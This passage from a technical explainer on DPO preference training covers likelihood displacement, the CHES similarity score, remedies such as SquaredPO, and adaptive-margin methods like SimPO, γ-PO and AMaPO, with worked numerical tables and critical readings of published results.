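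Wang and colleagues used the pattern to design a version of DPO that gradually shifts emphasis from the upward push to the downward one. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, standard DPO beat the SFT model 72.1% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and 67.1% for Llama 3 8B. Several versions of the new schedule won between 83.6% and 87.9% of the time for Qwen and between 69.5% and 77.5% for Llama. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

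The gains are also hard to reconcile with the removal tests. The schedule selected for Qwen used only the upward push for the first 100 steps and only the downward push from step 200. This nearly combines two changes that had each lowered win rates on their own. The difference might arise because the schedule doubles whichever push remains, or because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using validation data.

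## Why preferred responses can become less likely

As the worked pair showed, the DPO loss can fall even if the chosen response becomes less likely. The table compares two ways of reaching a margin of 1.0:

| Outcome | Log probability, chosen | Log probability, rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −35 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises | −38 | −43 | 0.2 and −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
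| Both fall | −45 | −50 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the policy is about 150 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. The chosen response often remains more likely than the rejected one, so displacement is a different problem from ranking a pair wrongly.

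Probabilities add up to one, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. A response with a log probability of −40 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so users would almost never have seen that exact text anyway. The quality of the responses that gain probability matters much more than the drop in the chosen one. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, for example because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

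Displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable and DPO usually improves models. In mathematics, few responses are correct, so probability displaced from a correct response almost always moves to wrong ones. This may be why several groups found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks.

### Displacement with one prompt and one-token answers

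Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training pairs, the length of the responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement requires any of these by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a particular statement. They gave each model a short round of SFT on such answers, then trained it with DPO for 100 steps at $\beta = 0.1$. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

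The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
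| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability moved to variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to tokens that meant something else. In OLMo-1B, five steps of training to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in all eight remaining runs.

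The rise of "Yes" did not last. By step 25, most of the probability in those runs had moved to "no" in lower case with a space before it, a harmless change. The effect was also rare in Gemma-2B. After five steps, "yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in only two of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.004, and "Yeah" was among them in one. The experiments show that displacement takes very little to cause and that probability can move temporarily to answers with the opposite meaning, but they do not show that it tends to be there when training ends.

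Displacement also occurred in models that had not undergone SFT, and with the IPO loss instead of DPO. SFT is therefore not a necessary cause of displacement, though it may affect its severity.

### Why similar responses cause displacement

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of two vectors. One is the hidden representation of the text so far, and the other is a learned vector for the token, called its unembedding and written $W_z$ for token $z$. To widen the gap between a chosen and a rejected token, a DPO step moves the hidden representation in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to

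$$\big\langle W_z, \; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each vector is a single number for how affirmative the token is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden representation in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, which is towards "Yes". The table shows the effect of one step of size 1:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
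|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No | −1 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The step reduced the loss because it made "No", the preferred response, 46 times as likely as "Never", the rejected one, up from 17 times. But "No" itself became less likely, because much of its probability moved to "Yes".

In a real model, the step also changes the token vectors, which raises the chosen token's score and lowers the rejected token's. Displacement occurs if the change in the hidden representation outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, the chosen token's likelihood gains less or falls more as the inner product $\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l} \rangle$ grows, and as the vectors of other likely tokens align more closely with the difference between the two vectors.

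The difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens can be nearly at right angles to the chosen token's vector. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. A step in this direction mostly affects something other than how much the model favours "No".

Other training pairs can make displacement worse. This clearly happens if the response chosen for one prompt is the rejected response for another. Even a pair with unrelated answers can contribute. If the model learns to prefer "Sure" to "Maybe" for one prompt, "Sure" may also become more likely for a second prompt, making the answer chosen there less likely.

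### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden representations at every position also matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \| H_w \|^2$$

The first term measures how closely the model's representations of the two responses align, and the second applies the same measure to the chosen response and itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score simplifies an exact expression that has a separate coefficient for every pair of positions. Razin and colleagues set all these coefficients to one because over 69% of them were positive in the datasets and models they checked. A developer can compute the score for a whole dataset in a single pass, without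 any training.

To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by their CHES scores. They then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses fell further in log probability in higher-scoring groups and became more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement. The first was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the second compared only the final hidden representations.

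Length may explain part of this success. Hidden representations nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so the first term grows with the length of the rejected response. High-scoring pairs tended to have a rejected response longer than the chosen one. The researchers did not report how well the difference in length alone predicts displacement. For filtering, they used a version of the score that averages over positions instead of summing.

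### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The clearest case of catastrophic displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled the answers as refusals or non-refusals. The researchers treated refusals as the preferred answers and used a reward model to break ties.

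After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the training should have raised it. The rate fell similarly on held-out prompts. Before DPO, the models refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal to another lowered the probability of both, and some of that probability moved to answers that complied.

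The researchers trained aggressively, using the largest learning rate they tried at which the loss still fell, so a more cautious setting might have done less damage. The damage is still notable because the data were on-policy and contained no examples that rewarded compliance over refusal. Refusal rates fell both when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

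They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. This prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. The filtered set contained fewer than 20 pairs, so the model also trained much less, which could explain why there was no fall but not why refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

As a developer might expect, most of the pairs the filter removed contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores. DPO also worked as intended, making the chosen responses more likely, on a separate dataset in which people had labelled the responses and every pair set a refusal against a non-refusal.

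### The disagreement over squeezing

Ren and Sutherland suggested that displacement results from the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely token mainly raises the probability of the most likely one. Razin and colleagues prove that the squeezing effect cannot cause displacement in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, once the chosen response is included. In that setting, responses are one token long and the hidden representation is fixed, so training changes only the token vectors.

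As with "Paris" and "Lyon", the two responses share a context, so a small step of size $s$ changes only two scores. It raises the chosen token's by $s$ and lowers the rejected token's by $s$. If their probabilities are $p_w$ and $p_l$, the change in the chosen token's log probability is

$$s\,(1 - p_w + p_l)$$

This is never negative, so it cannot make the chosen token less likely. But the chosen token did become less likely in the one-token experiments, so something else must cause displacement there. The obvious candidate is the movement of the hidden representation.

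Squeezing may still contribute when responses are longer, because the two pushes no longer cancel exactly. For long responses, the similarity account predicts when the chosen response will lose probability, but Razin and colleagues found it difficult to say in general which responses will gain it.

### Giving more weight to the chosen response

The most common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response to the loss:

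$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. In the gradient, the multiplier for the rejected response is still $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, but the multiplier for the chosen response becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, these multipliers are 0.027 and 0.127 at a margin of 1. At a margin of 3, they are 0.005 and 0.105, so training is almost ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The added term's gradient always pushes the chosen response's probability up, but the DPO gradient can still outweigh it.

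DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant, applies a correction only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability. It then subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$\lambda \beta \max\left(0, \; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)} \right)$$

DPO-Shift (2025) multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor below one, so lowering that response's probability increases the margin less. This makes the chosen response more probable but reduces the separation between the two responses somewhat.

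The next table applies each loss to the two outcomes for the worked pair, with coefficients chosen for illustration. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Loss | Chosen rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

All three changes make the first outcome better than the second, whereas DPO does not. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to such losses and confirm that a larger weight on the chosen response helps raise its probability. In their refusal experiment, they tried three values of $\lambda$ for the SFT term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate. The SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering by CHES score increased refusals more.

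### SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the KL penalty. They consider a wider family of penalties, each defined by a function $f$ of the probability ratio:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, f\!\left( \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right)$$

The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. For any suitable $f$, the same substitution that produces DPO gives a loss with the implicit reward $\beta f'(t)$, where $t$ is the probability ratio.

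The paper proves that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best policy under this weaker objective gives every response in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the ratio at which $f$ is smallest. For the KL divergence, the derivative $\log t + 1$ is zero at $t = 1/e$, so both chosen and rejected responses fall to at most 37% of their reference probability. For χPO, the limit is 57%.

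A penalty that is smallest at a ratio of one or more avoids this particular problem. Pipano and colleagues chose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} (\log t)^2$, which is smallest at exactly one. The resulting method, SquaredPO, has the implicit reward

$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta \, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the DPO reward with a $\beta$ that grows as the response becomes less likely. The table compares the two at $\beta = 0.01$, the value in the paper's experiments:

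| Change in log probability | Implicit reward, DPO | Implicit reward, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| +1 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| −1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| −2 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| −5 | −0.05 | −7.4 |

A large fall in the chosen response therefore increases the loss greatly. Under the same formula, a rejected response has to fall by only about 5 before the loss is almost zero and the pair stops contributing. The reward for a chosen response peaks when it has risen by 1, so rising further brings no benefit.

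Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The gap was smaller when they trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, at 35.57% and 1.64%. These percentages don't measure how far the likelihoods fell. Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

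GPT-4 also compared the trained Llama models' summaries with those of the original model:

| Epochs | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that long DPO training caused, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. The saturation of its loss could explain both results, because a model that stops changing early can't get much worse or much better. A developer who stopped DPO after one epoch would have done about as well. The comparison used standard DPO settings, which the researchers did not tune for SquaredPO. They also note that their condition on $f$ is necessary in theory for preventing displacement, but they have not proved it sufficient.

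### Lost abilities when chosen responses hold steady

A model can lose other abilities even when the chosen responses stay likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. Most pairs contrasted a long analytical answer with a shorter version that left out its figures and dates. The others contrasted a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

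Over eight training runs, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed close to zero while that of the rejected ones fell to about −14. The SFT term thus appears to have done its job, and over 96% of the margin came from the rejected responses. Yuan then tested the models on three tasks with 160 questions each. One was to extract three fields from a passage, another was to write a tool call, and the third was to sort a query into one of five categories by writing its label:

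| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in log probability per token, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting queries | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The change in extraction was small enough to count as equivalent under a test Yuan had specified in advance, with a tolerance of 5 points, but sorting became much worse. When the margin reached about 3, the models often invented labels, such as one naming a company's revenues for a particular quarter. Invented labels later became less common, but the share of queries given a valid but wrong label kept growing.

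Correct answers lost probability on all three tasks, even though the chosen responses in the training data did not. An SFT term helps maintain the probability of the responses it includes, but it may not do the same for good answers in a different format. Missing coverage alone cannot explain which task got worse, because the preference data contained no pairs for either sorting queries or extraction. The drop in probability is also not a reliable measure of the drop in accuracy. Correct tool calls lost nearly as much probability per token as correct labels, but accuracy on tool calls fell by less than 4 points.

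Yuan did not train a model without the SFT term, so the study cannot show whether the term reduced the damage or added to it. Training on long analytical answers might itself make a model worse at replying with a single label. The study also covers only one small model, and training updated only 0.034% of its parameters.

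## Fixed and adaptive margins

The remedies for likelihood displacement change how much the chosen response counts within a pair. Margin methods instead change how far the chosen response must pull ahead of the rejected one. They subtract a target margin $\gamma$ from the reward margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m - \gamma)$$

With a target margin $\gamma$, the gradient weight becomes $\sigma(\gamma - m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. In the worked pair, $m$ is 1.0, so a target of 0.5 raises the weight from 0.27 to 0.38 and the loss from 0.31 to 0.47. The weight is 0.5 when the margin equals the target and keeps falling as the margin grows past it.

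A positive target raises every pair's weight, though not by the same factor:

| Reward margin | Weight, no target | Weight, target of 0.5 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.60 |

A constant target raises the weights of badly ranked pairs only slightly, because those weights are already close to 1. It therefore shifts training towards pairs that the policy already ranks well, which is one reason researchers have tried giving each pair its own target.

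A target does not solve the problem of unanimous raters either, because the best margin is still infinite when all raters prefer the same response. When 80% of them prefer one response, a target of 0.5 raises the best margin from 1.39 to 1.73.

### SimPO and the constant target

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, combines a constant target, $\gamma$, with the length-normalised reward described earlier. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r - \gamma)$, where $r$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' average log probabilities per token. The logistic factor in the gradient falls to 0.5 when the chosen response's average is $\gamma/\beta$ higher than the rejected response's. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this gap is 0.5, which makes the chosen response's typical token 1.65 times as probable as the rejected response's.

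Dropping the reference model, as SimPO does, saves time and memory. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed SimPO and DPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. SimPO took 17.2 GPU hours on average, compared with 23.2 for DPO.

The constant target matters more in SimPO than it would in DPO, because DPO's reference model already supplies a target for each pair. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, make this visible by regrouping the terms of the reward margin:

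$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The second term acts as the target. In the worked pair it is −0.5, because the reference model favours the rejected response, so DPO sets a lower target for this pair than for one the reference model ranks correctly. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) describes this as a flaw, because it weakens the correction where the model is wrong. This argument fits the earlier finding that DPO seldom corrects pairs the reference model ranks wrongly.

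*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested a constant target margin in DPO itself, training Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and averaging over six random seeds. A target of 1 left the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at 11.7%, the same as for plain DPO. UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, preferred the answers of the model trained with the target 54.9% of the time.

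SimPO's published results are stronger. Deng and colleagues report that its length-controlled win rates were 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's on four versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues also found that SimPO beat DPO on this measure for all four of their models. But on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, DPO did better for two of them, by 32.7% to 31.5% for Llama 3 8B and 60.3% to 55.3% for Gemma 2 9B.

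DPO can also score higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

Hyperparameter settings explain some of this variation. Liao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with several settings and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations. For DPO, every $\beta$ they tried except 0.01 gave much lower scores, some of them below the SFT model's. SimPO's scores depended on both $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and tuning $\gamma$ improved them more, although the training curves looked similar throughout.

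They conclude that $\gamma$ is the setting worth adapting, arguing that $\beta$ only changes the steepness of the logistic function. This is overstated, because $\beta$ also changes the required difference in average log probability, which is $\gamma/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ at a fixed $\gamma$ doubles that difference.

### Labelled preference strength

ODPO (2024), or DPO with an offset, sets a larger target when annotators or a scoring model prefer the chosen response more strongly:

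$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( m - \alpha f(s_w - s_l) \big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the two responses, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $f$ is a function the developer chooses. Khorasani and colleagues implemented a version for HelpSteer3, whose annotators rate preferences from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). Their version sets the target at 0.75 times the rating. In the worked pair, a slight preference would give a weight of 0.44 and a strong one 0.78.

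The evidence for a gain is mixed. Chittepu and colleagues used the raw difference between UltraFeedback scores as the target. UltraRM scored the resulting answers higher than those from plain DPO 61.3% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate rose only from 11.7% to 12.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the HelpSteer3 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a separate reward model from the Skywork series scored ODPO's answers higher than DPO's on 52.8% of 800 prompts. The 95% confidence interval was 49.4% to 56.2%, so the two methods may be equally good.

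Strength labels can also multiply the loss instead of setting a target. A pair with twice the score difference then counts twice as much, but the margin at which its influence fades stays the same. In the UltraFeedback experiment, multiplying the loss did worse than setting a target, with a 53.7% win rate under UltraRM.

### A reward model's margin

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the strength of a preference from a reward model. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the same pairs and records $h$, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. It then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

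$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma\big(c(|h|)\, h\big)}{\sigma(h)}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when the two scores are close, equals 1 at a threshold $\tau$, and drops below 1 when they are further apart. Rho shows that, for close pairs with labels from the Bradley-Terry model, the best reward margin is $c\,h$ instead of $h$. If the scores differ by 1, about 73% of raters prefer the better response. With $c = 4$, MADPO trains the policy as if 98% did.

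Rho describes this as amplifying hard pairs, but MADPO also nearly removes close pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the label. With $c = 4$, the weight is 0.07 when the reward model favours the rejected response by 1. Close pairs on which the reward model agrees with the label get only a modest boost, since the weight is 1.34 at $h = 1$ and no value of $h$ takes it above about 1.42.

MADPO sets the weight to 1 for pairs with $h$ below $-\tau$, because the formula could give them enormous weights. The pairs whose labels conflict most with the reward model's scores are therefore not down-weighted. Rho tested this cap by swapping the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large score differences. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to those of ordinary DPO with it.

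The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The table gives MADPO's net win rate, which is wins minus losses, over a range of sampling temperatures:

| Opponent | Net win rate of MADPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 to +68.0 |
| DPO | +30.9 to +35.0 |
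| β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch | +2.2 to +11.3 |

Most of the gain came from close pairs. When Rho changed only their weights, the net win rate over the original model was 80% to 83%, compared with 42% to 45% for DPO. Changing only the weights of clear pairs gave 48% to 52%. This smaller effect is to be expected, because the weight of a clear, correctly labelled pair cannot fall below 0.5, so reweighting lowers the pair's best margin by at most 0.69. The experiment did not separate the effect of boosting agreed labels from that of nearly removing disputed ones.

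### The policy's current margins

Other methods set each target from the policy's own margins during training, so they need no scores or extra model. They differ in which pairs they assign larger targets.

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, gives larger targets to pairs with larger margins. For a batch with margins $m_i$, it looks for targets $\gamma_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i -\log \sigma(m_i - \gamma_i) + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, u), \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

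where $u$ is the uniform distribution. The first term lowers targets where they are hardest to meet. Because the average target stays fixed, pairs with large margins receive the difference. The second term keeps the targets close to one another. The policy then trains with these targets held constant.

Giving each pair its own target changes the weights only modestly. Suppose two pairs have margins of 0 and 3. With a common target of 0.5, their weights are 0.62 and 0.08. With separate targets of 0.3 and 0.7, the weights become 0.57 and 0.09, so the pair with the smaller margin still counts about six times as much as the other.

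Sun and colleagues interpret the method as label smoothing, which treats each label as having some chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Their formula is an approximation that assumes changes in the target are small compared with the margin, which is not true for the ambiguous pairs the method is meant to help. Lowering the target for a correctly ranked pair also makes $\varepsilon$ negative, so $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret as an error rate.

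The tests of γ-PO used four instruction-tuned models. Each model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Applied to SimPO, γ-PO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 1.9 for Mistral 7B and 5.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 or 1.5 points, so only the Qwen gain is clearly larger than the noise. The paper's headline gain of 4.4% is relative to the other methods' scores, not a difference in percentage points.

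Sun and colleagues also swapped some training labels at random. The table shows Mistral's average over three scores, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard:

| Labels swapped | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |

γ-PO did better at every noise level. If its advantage came from ignoring wrong labels, though, the difference should grow as more labels are wrong, and it does not.

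AMaPO, the method of Deng and colleagues, does the opposite and gives targets only to pairs that lag behind. It starts from SimPO's score difference $r$ and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of this difference over the batch:

$$g = \max\left( \frac{\mu - r}{s}\, \mu, \; 0 \right), \qquad \text{target} = \begin{cases} \beta e^{g} & \text{if } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \end{cases}$$

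The target jumps from zero to at least $\beta$ as soon as a pair falls below the mean. The next table uses a batch with $\mu = s = 1$ and sets $\beta = 3$, roughly the best value in the paper:

| Score difference $r$ | Target | Weight, no target | Weight, AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 22.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

AMaPO therefore works almost like a switch, and the pairs just below the mean gain the most. The formula also assumes that the mean $\mu$ is positive. If it were negative, the pairs above the mean would get targets instead.

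On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.4 to 4.4 points higher than SimPO's. Ablations of its rule that well-ranked pairs get no target had mixed results. Without the rule, the win rate of Llama 3 8B fell from 26.3% to 22.3% when Deng and colleagues started training from their own SFT model. When they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, the win rate rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7.

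α-DPO (2024) replaces the fixed reference model with a blend of the reference model and the current policy. Since the reference term acts as a target, the target now moves with the policy. It rises most for pairs that the policy has already learned to separate, so those pairs keep more weight than they would in DPO. In this respect α-DPO resembles γ-PO more than AMaPO. Deng and colleagues found it 0.5 points ahead of AMaPO on the instruction-tuned Llama model, but 7.1 points behind on Mistral after SFT.

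### Comparisons between preferences

Annotators may find it difficult to score the strength of a preference consistently. Chittepu and colleagues propose asking them a simpler question: which of two preferences is stronger? The pairs may belong to different prompts. The weaker pair's current margin then becomes the target for the stronger one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-PoP}} = -\log \sigma\Big( m_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}\big(\hat{m}_{\text{weak}},\, 0,\, M\big) \Big)$$

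Clipping keeps the target between 0 and a maximum $M$. The margin with a hat is computed from a slowly updated average of the policy, because targets from the policy itself changed so quickly that the loss could explode. If the pair in the worked example is the stronger one and the other pair has a margin of 0.4, the weight is 0.35.

Only the stronger preference pair in each match contributes a gradient. In DPO-PoP-random, the researchers matched pairs at random, so strong pairs trained the policy often and the weakest hardly at all. In DPO-PoP-iter, they matched every pair with two weaker ones, so that all pairs counted about equally.

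They first derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback scores and trained Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate over DPO, UltraRM as judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| DPO, score difference as target | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO-PoP-random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| DPO-PoP-iter | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

Giving weak preferences equal weight made the implicit reward much better at ranking held-out pairs, but the policy wrote worse answers than it did with random matching. The comparisons may account for little of the extra accuracy, since the accuracy of DPO-PoP-iter rose slightly when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones.

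In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged which of 5,000 preferences from UltraFeedback were stronger. Its judgements matched the order implied by the scores 75.4% of the time. UltraRM scored DPO-PoP-random's answers higher than DPO's 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the method that used the score difference as its target. The two margin methods had length-controlled win rates of 11.1% and 10.4%, too close to show which was better. These experiments did not test the format with human annotators.

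### A noise scale for each prompt

Some prompts produce less reliable preferences than others, for example because the request is unclear. UNM-DPO, the method of Khorasani and colleagues, combines a target for labelled strength with a learned scale $q$ for each prompt. With strength $k$ and a coefficient $\tau$, the two versions replace the reward margin in the loss with

$$\frac{m}{q} - \tau k \quad \text{(advantage-only)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{m - \tau k}{q} \quad \text{(whole-residual)}$$

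In the first version, the required margin is $\tau k q$, so it grows with the scale $q$. In the second, the required margin stays at $\tau k$, and $q$ changes how sharply the loss responds when the policy misses it. If the worked pair has a target of 2, it falls short by 1, and the second version gives it a weight of 0.73 when $q = 1$, 0.31 when $q = 2$ and 1.76 when $q = 0.5$. These weights include the division of the gradient by $q$.

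To estimate the scale, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. They measured each pair's margin with the policy that was not trained on its prompt. They then trained a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. Pairs that miss their targets raise the scale, so prompts on which the auxiliary policies perform badly tend to lose influence.

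A prompt can have a high scale even when its raters were reliable. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison cannot determine a prompt's scale, and 22,112 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts have only one distinct pair. Their condition for recovering the scale from comparisons held for 12 prompts. They also show that variation in response length can produce different scales for otherwise similar prompts, so they developed a version that divides each response's log probability ratio by its length.

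The next table separates the two changes. It gives the win rate over DPO for Llama 3.1 8B on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with the Skywork reward model as judge. All four versions use strength targets and a reference model:

| Reward | No prompt scale | Learned prompt scale |
|---|---|---|
| Summed over the response | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Averaged per token | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The learned scale helped clearly only when combined with length normalisation. SimPO scored 58.9% in the same test, ahead of three of the four versions. On AlpacaEval, the best version had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale. Each result comes from one training run. The method needs considerably more compute than DPO because it uses five auxiliary policies.

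### Mutual information and a beta for each pair

Liao and colleagues argue that the policy's log probabilities are a poor guide to which pairs are hard, because stock phrases such as "That's a great question" are probable after almost any prompt. Their method, RMiPO, uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable a response becomes when the model sees the prompt:

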